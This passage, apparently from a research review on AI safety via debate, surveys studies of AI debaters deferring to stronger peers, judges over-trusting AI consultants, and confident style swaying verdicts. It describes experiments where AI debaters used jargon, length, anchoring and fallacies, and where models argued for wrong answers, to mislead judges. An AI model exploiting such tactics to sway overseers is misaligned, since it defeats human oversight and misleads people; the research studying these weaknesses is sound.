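A good record is a sensible reason to defer, and a better one than a title, but this record was invented and the models could check the peer's argument. A debater told that its opponent usually wins such arguments might similarly lean towards the opponent's answer before finding anything wrong with its own. However, the experiment measured a shift in preference, not how often the models gave up correct answers.

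Qu and colleagues found that job titles had a modest effect. They showed each model the answers of six simulated peers, three correct and three spread over different wrong options. Calling one peer a "team leader" or "research director" raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. Agreement among the peers mattered much more. When all six gave the same wrong answer, harmful revision was 62.9% without a title and 65.0% with one.

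In a second test, the peers with titles all backed one answer and the peers without titles backed another. As the number with titles rose from one to five, the models moved to the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. But each added title also moved a peer from the other side, so the titled group grew from a minority of one to a majority of five, and the models may have been following the larger group. The test used four small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

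### Human experts and other models

If models defer to status, they might defer more to people than to each other. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested this by asking yes-or-no questions of four mid-sized or large models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1). They told each model that up to nine friends, human experts or other language models had all given the same answer.

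On reading-comprehension questions, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when nine experts had supposedly chosen it, and 16.0% of the time when nine language models had. They got about 11% of these questions wrong without seeing any outside answers, so wrong answers from other models may have added only about five percentage points. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the models kept their original answer on 93% of the questions. When they changed it, they chose the expert's answer 91% of the time.

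The word "expert" explains more of this than the word "human". Friends had about as much influence as other language models, and when a friend and a language model disagreed, most changes were towards the language model. Bajaj and Tiganj did not test a language model described as an expert, the case that matters most for debate between AIs.

Soffer and colleagues found the opposite preference when nobody had special expertise. Their models adopted a wrong answer 17.4% of the time when it came from a majority of AI assistants and 11.8% when it came from a majority of people. Models do not seem to favor humans just for being human. Whether a debater yields probably depends more on how competent the opponent sounds than on whether it is a machine.

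### Stronger peers and a powerless instructor

A capable opponent can also persuade a model without being labelled as capable. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), Ko, Shin and colleagues had one model make a decision after reading five peers' answers and short explanations. They secretly instructed some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. As the decider, Qwen2.5 7B did worse against three adversaries running on the larger Qwen2.5 14B than against three copies of itself. Qwen2.5 14B did better when its adversaries ran on the smaller model.

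In one transcript, a Qwen2.5 7B model sided with a single Qwen2.5 14B adversary against four peers who were right. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration and do not report how often this happened. In their main experiments, most models held up well against one or two adversaries but did much worse against three.

The deciding model also never learned which peer was stronger. It had only the explanations to go on, so it may have yielded because the stronger model argued better. That would be a failure to see through a bad argument, which is different from conceding too early. Ko and colleagues came closer to testing presumed strength when they told the adversaries to present themselves as experienced and trustworthy experts. This lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B on hard exam questions but did not further lower that of Qwen2.5 7B. The larger model may have been more responsive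 to the claim because it understood the text better. Any speaker can make such claims, true or not, so a debater should ignore them.

Other evidence suggests that models don't always defer to a model labeled as the authority. Tak and colleagues labeled one model in each group of three the "instructor" and the other two "students", and gave all three the same information. The instructors got only 14.5% of the speaking turns, when an equal share would have been a third. The groups also didn't reliably follow an instructor that was right. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores fell by 0.295 in groups whose instructor started with the correct answer and by 0.096 in the others.

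This does not mean that the label made a correct instructor less persuasive, because a group with a correct member has more accuracy to lose, and the researchers do not report matched groups without the label. The result does show that an assigned role is not enough to make models follow a leader, which fits the finding that titles influence them less than track records do. Unlike in the credential test, these models could talk to each other, and the instructor was outnumbered two to one.

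Models that actually debate each other may be overconfident rather than too quick to concede. Prasad and Nguyen found in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) that both sides became more confident of victory as a debate went on. Only one side can win, so their chances cannot add up to more than 100%. If each puts its own chance at 75%, at least one estimate is too high by 25 points or more.

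A debater that overestimates its chance of winning will keep arguing for too long. This is the best reason to doubt that AI systems that yield in discussions will also yield in debates. But a debater can be confident of winning overall and still drop an objection that it thinks the opponent can answer, and a rating of its chances doesn't show which objections it dropped.

### Conformity, persuasion and being asked again

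A model may change its answer after reading its peers' responses for reasons other than deference. Their arguments may have persuaded it, or its answers may be so unstable that it would have changed this one anyway.

Models can change many of their answers without meeting any disagreement. In one condition, Qu and colleagues had all six peers say they were unsure, and the models still changed 25.3% of their answers. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each changed about 44%, while Qwen2.5-7B changed 7% and Gemma-2-9B 9%. The peers' uncertainty may itself create doubt, so this is not quite the same as asking each model again on its own. Even so, counting every change by Mistral-7B as a concession would greatly exaggerate how much it deferred.

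Two of the studies did have models answer again without seeing their peers' responses. Li and colleagues started from the same first answers and let each model either read its peers' responses or reconsider with only its own previous answer. Across 12 comparisons, the panels that reconsidered alone were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than those that read peers' responses if a tied vote counted as wrong. When ties got partial credit, the difference ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better. Much of the benefit of reading peers' responses therefore came from breaking ties. Panels that reconsidered alone also turned fewer correct majorities into wrong ones, so reading peers' responses did cause some of those reversals.

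Batra and colleagues used a similar control to find out when a model switches its answer. In cases where the model went on to change its answer, they interrupted it before it had written any reasoning and made it answer immediately. Qwen3.5-9B already gave its eventual new answer 65% of the time after reading its peers' responses, compared with 22% when reconsidering alone. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap for Llama. In many cases, then, the model had in effect switched before writing any reasoning, so the explanation that followed is poor evidence of why it switched.

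A quick switch could still be a response to a good argument. To test this, the researchers showed models either the peers' answers without the reasoning or the reasoning without the final answer. The reasoning moved Qwen's preference about twice as far as the answers alone, which suggests persuasion more than copying. The test doesn't fully separate the two, because an argument usually makes clear which answer it supports even without its last line. Even when a model is persuaded, the reasoning that persuaded it can be wrong.

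Models gave extra weight to text presented as their own. When the researchers swapped the labels so that a peer's message appeared as the model's own earlier opinion, the model's preference for the answer in that message rose in all three cases, by a factor of 2 to 4. This should make a debater somewhat less likely to abandon a position it has already defended.

Whatever the cause, agreement after a discussion is weak evidence. After three rounds, groups of three models were unanimous on a wrong answer 3 to 7 percentage points more often than groups that had reconsidered alone. Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent voters the three models were worth, using

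n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the models in whether they are right. If they err independently, ρ is 0 and n is 3. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and n is 1. On questions that had first divided them, three models were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of discussion, and between 1.7 and 2.1 after twelve rounds alone. With debaters like these, it would be unsafe for a judge to accept a claim because both sides agree on it, as the rules for the physics debates allowed, since the second debater's agreement adds almost nothing to the first one's claim.

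Asking models to reason more helps only partly. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, a prompt to think step by step cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when all the peers were wrong, but it also made models less willing to accept a correction. A prompt to reflect again after answering had the same drawback, as it mostly sent models back to their first answer, whether or not that answer was right.

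### What training to win might change

Nearly all of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may give way less. Tak and colleagues ran 1,000 groups that included at least one copy of GPT-5, and models in them often followed the majority but never moved to a worse answer by doing so. The groups finished with an average score of 0.98, but they also started with scores near the maximum, so there were few wrong majorities to follow. Models could still give way on questions that are hard even for the strongest model, which are the questions debate is meant for. Li and colleagues found some switches from right to wrong answers in all eleven of their tests with models that reason at length before answering.

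Because a zero-sum reward gives a debater nothing for conceding, training to win should reduce outright resignation and weaken any habit of agreeing for the sake of harmony. It does not necessarily remove the effect of presumed strength. A debater without room for all its objections will tend to drop those it expects the opponent to answer. If it has trained only against copies of itself, it has learned how often a copy can answer an objection. It may overestimate how often an opponent it believes to be far stronger can do so, and leave out an objection that would have won.

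Training models not to yield can also go too far. In Yao and colleagues' discussions between models, the most accurate combinations usually included both agreeable and stubborn models, because a model that never yields cannot accept a correction. This matters less in a judged debate, where the judge settles the question, but it would matter if users later relied on the same model to admit its mistakes.

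All of this is untested, because none of these experiments compares how readily a model yields before and after training to win. Nor does any of them measure whether a debater in a judged debate drops a point it could have defended when told how far ahead its opponent can see. The track-record experiment could be adapted to do both. Researchers could give a model the same defensible position each time, tell it that its opponent has worked out either two replies or ten, and let it concede or continue. They would then play out the disputes it conceded to see whether the model could have defended its position, and repeat the test with a copy trained on debate.

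## How far judges go along with a stronger AI

Researchers can give judges questions with known answers to find those who accept an AI's answers too readily, but they can't detect the problem from a single accuracy figure.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A trusting judge accepts 58 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. A suspicious judge accepts 42 of the right answers and only 4 of the wrong ones. Each makes 22 mistakes, so both are 78% accurate. But the trusting judge accepts half of the AI's wrong answers, which suggests too much deference, while the suspicious judge rejects 30% of its right answers, which suggests too little. Telling the trusting judge to be more careful might turn it into the suspicious one, with no gain in accuracy. To improve a judge, a method has to lower one error rate without raising the other by as much.

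These error rates show which way a judge leans, but not whether the judge deferred or was persuaded. To find that out, researchers have to look at what the judge did before ruling.

### Judges who hear only one side

Most of the early experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters could read a short story and the judge could not, so the debaters stood in for experts. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with skilled human debaters. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that they had hired half of New York University's debate team and that judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy.

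In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models, which could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the story. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges did so 88%, 78% and 60% of the time.

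The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests that consultancy could induce automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and notes that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. However, Khan and colleagues found that making consultants more persuasive helped them more when they argued for wrong answers, so even a judge who weighed every argument carefully could have made more mistakes.

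Michael said that the AI judge in this experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The consultant was right in half of the sessions, so a judge that believed it 90% of the time regardless of the truth would be 50% accurate. The judge's actual accuracy was 54%. If r is the share of right consultants it believed and w is the share of wrong ones, then

(r + w) / 2 = 0.90 and (r + 1 − w) / 2 = 0.54,

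which gives r = 0.94 and w = 0.86. The judge would have accepted 86% of the wrong answers it heard. This is only a rough estimate, because Michael gave the 90% figure from memory and it may not describe exactly the same sessions as the 54%.

People were better at resisting wrong consultants. Their accuracy of 78% implies that r − w was about 0.56, so they must have rejected at least 56% of the wrong consultants, even if they believed every right one. They were most often misled because they had failed to get the consultant to produce the key quotations. In debates, they most often chose wrongly because the debater with the right answer had argued it badly.

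An AI judge that believes nearly everyone makes consultancy look worse than it needs to. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Michael therefore trained a calibrated judge, whose confidence matches how often it is right, and also trained a Llama model to debate. According to Michael, debate was still the only method in which stronger AIs made the judge significantly more accurate, so its benefit did not depend on a gullible judge. For consultancy, he now claimed only that accuracy did not improve significantly, whereas before he had claimed that it declined. The earlier judge's credulity may have caused some of that decline.

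Ansh Radhakrishnan also trained the judge in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the gain came from judging arguments better, not from memorising answers. The trained judge was still much less accurate when the dishonest debater was stronger.

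In all of these experiments, the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding problems that the judge could see in full. On those problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This raised the question of whether debate can help a judge that has all the evidence but is less able to use it.

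### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues studied this with 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. In each debate, one AI proposed an answer, a copy of that AI acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was correct. They compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

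They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. For right answers, the F1 score is

2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of right answers the judge accepts, b the number of wrong answers it accepts, and c the number of right answers it rejects. The score for wrong answers uses the same formula, with a as the number of wrong answers the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 75 answers in 100 are right and a judge accepts everything, its accuracy is a respectable 75%. But its F1 scores are 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

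The table compares consultancy and debate. The error columns give shares of all questions, and the last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% | 99% → 98% |
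| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, logic | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points. The smallest gain was in the pairing of the two larger Qwen models, where it fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. In all three pairings, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, so it had not simply become more likely to reject any answer.

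The judge's errors look worse as a share of the wrong answers alone. About 26% of Qwen3.5-122B's answers were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly 61% of those after consultancy and 33% after debate.

In the Claude pairing, the judge went from trusting the proposer too little to trusting it too much. When Opus 4.5 saw only the proposed answer, it rejected about 35% of the right answers and accepted about 41% of the wrong ones. After the proposer explained and defended its answer, the judge rejected only 4% of the right answers but accepted 70% of the wrong ones. With a critic present, it rejected 1% of the right answers and accepted 47% of the wrong ones. The explanation helped the judge recognise good solutions that it could not have found itself, but it also led the judge to accept more wrong answers, and the critic reversed most of that increase.

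Debate helped only where the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was from the answer alone. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the pairing with the smallest Qwen judge it was better by only 0.7 points. In all five pairings the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage was not enough to make debate help. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the benefit of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge was much better at spotting wrong answers without a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

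In a preliminary test on code, giving the judge two consultants, each defending its own answer, did not help by itself. The judge showed no clear gain in the larger Qwen pairing and did 5.6 points worse in the smaller one.

### Claims to check and testimony to summarize

Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges that treat the critic's objections as testimony to summarize from judges that treat them as claims to verify. The judges in the two pairings that gained nothing from debate mostly summarized, while the others verified. A judge that verifies does some work of its own, such as tracing the program on a new input or deriving the puzzle's rule again, rather than just repeating what the AIs said and picking a side.

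One problem asked for a program that builds a tree of n points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program refused only sums below n. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case, and accepted the program. When a critic argued that the limit was too low, the judge made up its own case, a tree of three points with a sum of 3. The program would accept that request even though the smallest possible sum for three points is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

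The gpt-oss-20B judge handled a similar objection very differently. The proposer's program was right except when the input was zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic correctly said that the program failed on zero but misstated what it would print. The judge then wrote a table of test cases in which it claimed that the program treated zero as a special case and printed 1. The program had no such special case, but the judge accepted the answer with 99% confidence.

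That judge had checked something in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate. When it saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement, the figure was 16%, compared with 67% for the answer alone. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less once a critic had spoken. These judges may have left the checking to the two AIs, much as a debater might resign because it assumes a strong opponent has checked the point.

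The drop in checking barely affected the judges' macro-F1, probably because the critics were about as accurate as the judges. A judge who relies on such a critic instead of checking loses little accuracy on average. The loss would be larger if the critic were dishonest or had missed the same flaw as the proposer.

The judges in the three successful pairings may also have deferred, but to the critic. Their macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's own, as it would if they had copied its verdicts. The high rates of checking suggest that they did more than copy. But another AI, Claude Opus, scored the checking, and no human had verified its scores. The rates in the table also cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct.

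The same reviewer found that in at least 89% of the verdicts that wrongly accepted a puzzle answer, the judge had adopted the proposer's rule and gone through the proposer's examples without testing the rule on the grid that mattered. A judge can therefore work hard and still check only what the stronger AI has chosen to show it.

Judges also erred by trusting too little. In one case, the proposer wrote a correct program and the critic rightly agreed with it, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge invented a bug that the code explicitly guarded against and rejected the program. Its prompt had told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to verify everything independently. Removing these instructions raised the judge's macro-F1 after consultancy by 8 points but made gpt-oss-20B a worse judge, so whether a warning against deference helps can depend on the judge.

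Almost all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only that statement gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who read the full debate. In the weakest pairing, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from reject to accept and 28 from accept to reject, without making the judge more accurate overall. A longer debate can thus lead a weak judge to accept answers it would otherwise have rejected. These results concern single verdicts, and longer debates might still be useful for training.

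### People who changed their minds

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start with a mistaken belief. They recruited 507 people for five experiments that asked about little-known scientific developments, such as whether anyone has built a supersonic airliner or photographed a black hole. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, heard from one or two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then, in the main conditions, chose again. Those in the debate condition read three rounds of argument, while those in consultancy questioned a single AI.

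In the main debate result, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups' final scores are too close to show on their own that debate was better.

The direction in which people changed their minds is more informative. In the debate group, 4 of the 38 people who started with the right answer abandoned it (about 11%), compared with 18 of 41 in consultancy (44%). This gap in harmful revision, as it was called earlier for AI discussions, is too large to attribute easily to chance. Rates of beneficial revision were similar, with 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer correcting it in debate (35%) and 16 of 39 in consultancy (41%).

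People in consultancy were therefore about as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one, which is what one would expect if they moved towards whichever side the AI defended. Their accuracy did not improve, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the debate group, where confidence rose from 58 to 68.

Debate mainly kept people who were already right from being misled, and people accepted about as many corrections with debate as without it. Among participants whose general belief about the topic was mistaken, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong statement after the debate.

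Confident participants were right more often in these debates. Those who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% of all participants who had read a debate on the question they answered. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges, but it may depend on how the debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), debaters exploited judges' biases, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

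### AI judges with planted beliefs

The AI judges in the same study gained much less. Without any special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the others changed little. These judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

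Carro and colleagues planted a true or false belief about the general topic in the judge's instructions so that judges would be wrong more often. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, consultancy and debate had opposite effects. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% for judges with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% for those with a false one, as both groups moved towards the consultant's side whether or not it was right. After debate, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for those with a false one.

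The same judge followed a single AI too readily but was too hard to correct when two AIs disagreed. People who hear two experts disagree may also feel free to keep their own opinion. However, the judge had been told to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of its resistance may have come from following the first instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the same instructions, and its accuracy when it started with a false belief rose from 4% to 20% after a debate.

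The small open models had a different weakness. Gemma-3-4B, with no planted belief, fell from 72% to 48% accuracy after reading debates. It largely favoured whichever argument it read first, and was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first but 27% of the time when it came second. Both arguments came from the same model, so deference to a far stronger AI would not explain this preference.

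*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported that AI judges were more accurate than people on claims about COVID-19. After debates, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. How AI judges compare with people may depend on how strongly the instructions hold a judge to a belief.

### Judges who give way to each other

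A panel might be safer than one judge because a single credulous member cannot decide the case. Carro and colleagues tested this with people by grouping participants into threes after the experiment and counting their votes. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group members had never met, so they could not influence each other.

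In a separate condition, people read a debate, gave a verdict and then talked it over in small groups. The discussion made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the minority gave way 54% of the time and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

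Judges in the minority also gave way more often when they were right. Those who held the correct answer abandoned it in 25.8% of cases, while those who held a wrong answer switched to the correct one in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges who were right had been slightly more confident before the discussion, so lower confidence does not explain why they gave way more often. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas.

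The difference between right and wrong minorities in the three-judge panels was not statistically significant, so it only weakly suggests that false answers are more persuasive among identical judges. The evidence that judges followed the majority is stronger. In the uniform panels, they were deferring to the larger number of judges, because every member was equally capable.

### What the judges knew about the AI

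None of these experiments varied what the judge was told about the AI's ability while keeping the arguments the same. Khan and colleagues changed how persuasive the AIs were, Elasky and colleagues changed the models and the protocol, and Carro and colleagues changed the protocol and the judges. If anyone has run a debate experiment that changes only the description of the debater, it is not widely known.

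The results are limited evidence about presumed strength, because a judge may agree more with a stronger consultant for writing better arguments, without having any opinion about its ability. In the study with human participants, the debate screen called the AIs only "Debater 1" and "Debater 2". In another condition, people discussed their verdicts with two AI judges without being told who or what they were talking to. These participants had little reason to defer to an AI's reputation.

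The closest evidence comes from group discussions in which invented track records shifted AI models' preferences, but those models were not judging a debate. Researchers could test judges the same way by keeping the consultancy transcripts fixed and describing the consultant to some judges as a small, outdated model and to others as a leading one. If the more impressive description made judges accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, they would be deferring to the description. Judges who accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones would still be telling the two apart, and the extra trust would have made their judgments more accurate.

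## How confident presentation sways judges

A judge can't see how far ahead an AI has worked out its case, and has to guess from what it writes. Length, technical vocabulary, quick replies and a firm tone all suggest preparation, because people who write that way have usually prepared. A language model can easily produce all of these whether or not it has checked anything. Like a debater's claim that no reply exists, they are evidence only if they appear more often when the AI is right. A judge who treats them as reliable signs of preparation will think the AI has looked further ahead than it has.

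Judges who give in to a confidently written AI argument may be persuaded by its reasons, by its fluency (how smooth, detailed and assured it is), or by the assumption that the AI must know better. Few experiments separate these influences cleanly.

### Detective debates in four styles

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes a direct test of whether style can change a verdict. Language models debated who was guilty in four short detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without the story, and chose a suspect, earning a small bonus for choosing correctly.

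In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. One style kept returning to the facts that side had presented first, because people tend to give early information too much weight (anchoring). Another used professional-sounding jargon, a third was needlessly long, and a fourth relied on a logical fallacy that judges might overlook. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in only some of these debates.

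The styles moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. No single style's effect was statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show whether one style works better than another.

The styles helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. In debates without any rewriting, participants chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time. They did so 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used one of the styles, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point average is half the gap between those last two figures. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so chance may explain part of the difference between speakers.

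The effect is probably larger than the same styles would have in unscreened debates. Six AI judges ruled on each rewritten debate before any participant saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one judge moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away; otherwise they regenerated it. Training a debater to win would also favour whatever persuades the judge, but the researchers told these models to use the styles, so the experiment doesn't show that models would learn them unprompted.

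The evidence from the story stayed the same, so the shift more likely came from fluency than from reasons. However, the longer version also included an extra supporting reason, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two. Jargon and length could also have made a debater seem more expert, in which case some judges were deferring to presumed ability.

About 55% of judges who read a rewritten debate reported noticing bias, but so did 49% of those who read an unaltered one. Only 30% correctly named the rewritten side. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no more accurate about the culprit. Judges answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had rejected it. Familiarity with detective stories didn't clearly help either. Judges who said they knew the genre well were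 right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not.

The judges' written explanations suggest that looking for contradictions might help, since it is a way of checking a case. Of the 8 judges who cited an inconsistency when explaining their verdict on a rewritten debate, 2 chose the rewritten side, compared with 119 of the 188 others who gave explanations. But eight judges are a very small sample, and all of them had judged the easiest story. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, though they still chose the rewritten side in 31 of 45 cases.

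### What an AI knows and what its users think it knows

A confident tone would do no harm if an AI used it only when it was right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how far models fall short of this. They had 122 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see.

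One of their measures asks how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

AUC = P(confidence in a random right answer > confidence in a random wrong answer).

Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the people reading their explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. So the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about their reliability, but little of it reached the readers.

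Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well calibrated the models and their readers were. Someone who gives a 90% chance to answers that are right 60% of the time is off by 30 points. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's calibration and the reader's, both measured against the model's accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy.

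In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and said how sure it was. More reasons should have helped readers who were following them, so the extra confidence probably came from fluency or an impression of expertise.

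Readers were less confident in a model's answer when it opened with "I am not sure" than when it opened with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the model said it was sure. Among answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at recognising wrong answers.

Participants did not choose better answers, however, because they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. They would therefore have done better to defer, even though the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, got only about half of the questions right. An opponent in a debate could help by supplying the alternative answer.

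Expressions of doubt can also be mere style. Asked a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible. A debater with a zero-sum reward instead has an incentive to sound sure, whatever its internal confidence.

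Showing people more of the model's reasoning does not reliably stop them from accepting wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before answering, judged 64.5% of its answers to be correct, and about 42% of those were wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust even when they give the answer little support.

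In five experiments described in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, people with access to the AI became more confident but were right about a third as often as people without it. Rewarding accuracy made them consult the AI less and overrule it more, but they still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI. A debate judge who is similarly reluctant to admit uncertainty could rule too soon.

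### Trials of persuasive AI

Experiments show how much a capable AI can sway people when it argues for a wrong answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human chatted with them, arguing for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

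People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by about 8 points. The researchers told quiz takers only that their partner could be a person or an AI, which gave them less reason to defer to Claude's reputation, though some may have guessed from its style that it was an AI.

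Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", than the human persuaders did. It also led them by roughly 8 points in how often people chose the answer being argued for, and in the statistical analysis these words accounted for about 1.5 points of that lead. But another model, DeepSeek v3, used them even more and was less persuasive, so sounding certain explains at most a small part of Claude's lead.

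Sheer volume may matter more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters, in arguing for British policy positions. The debaters moved participants' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

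In these conversations, the AIs used fewer words of extreme certainty than the people did. But the AIs' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI made roughly 37 factual claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

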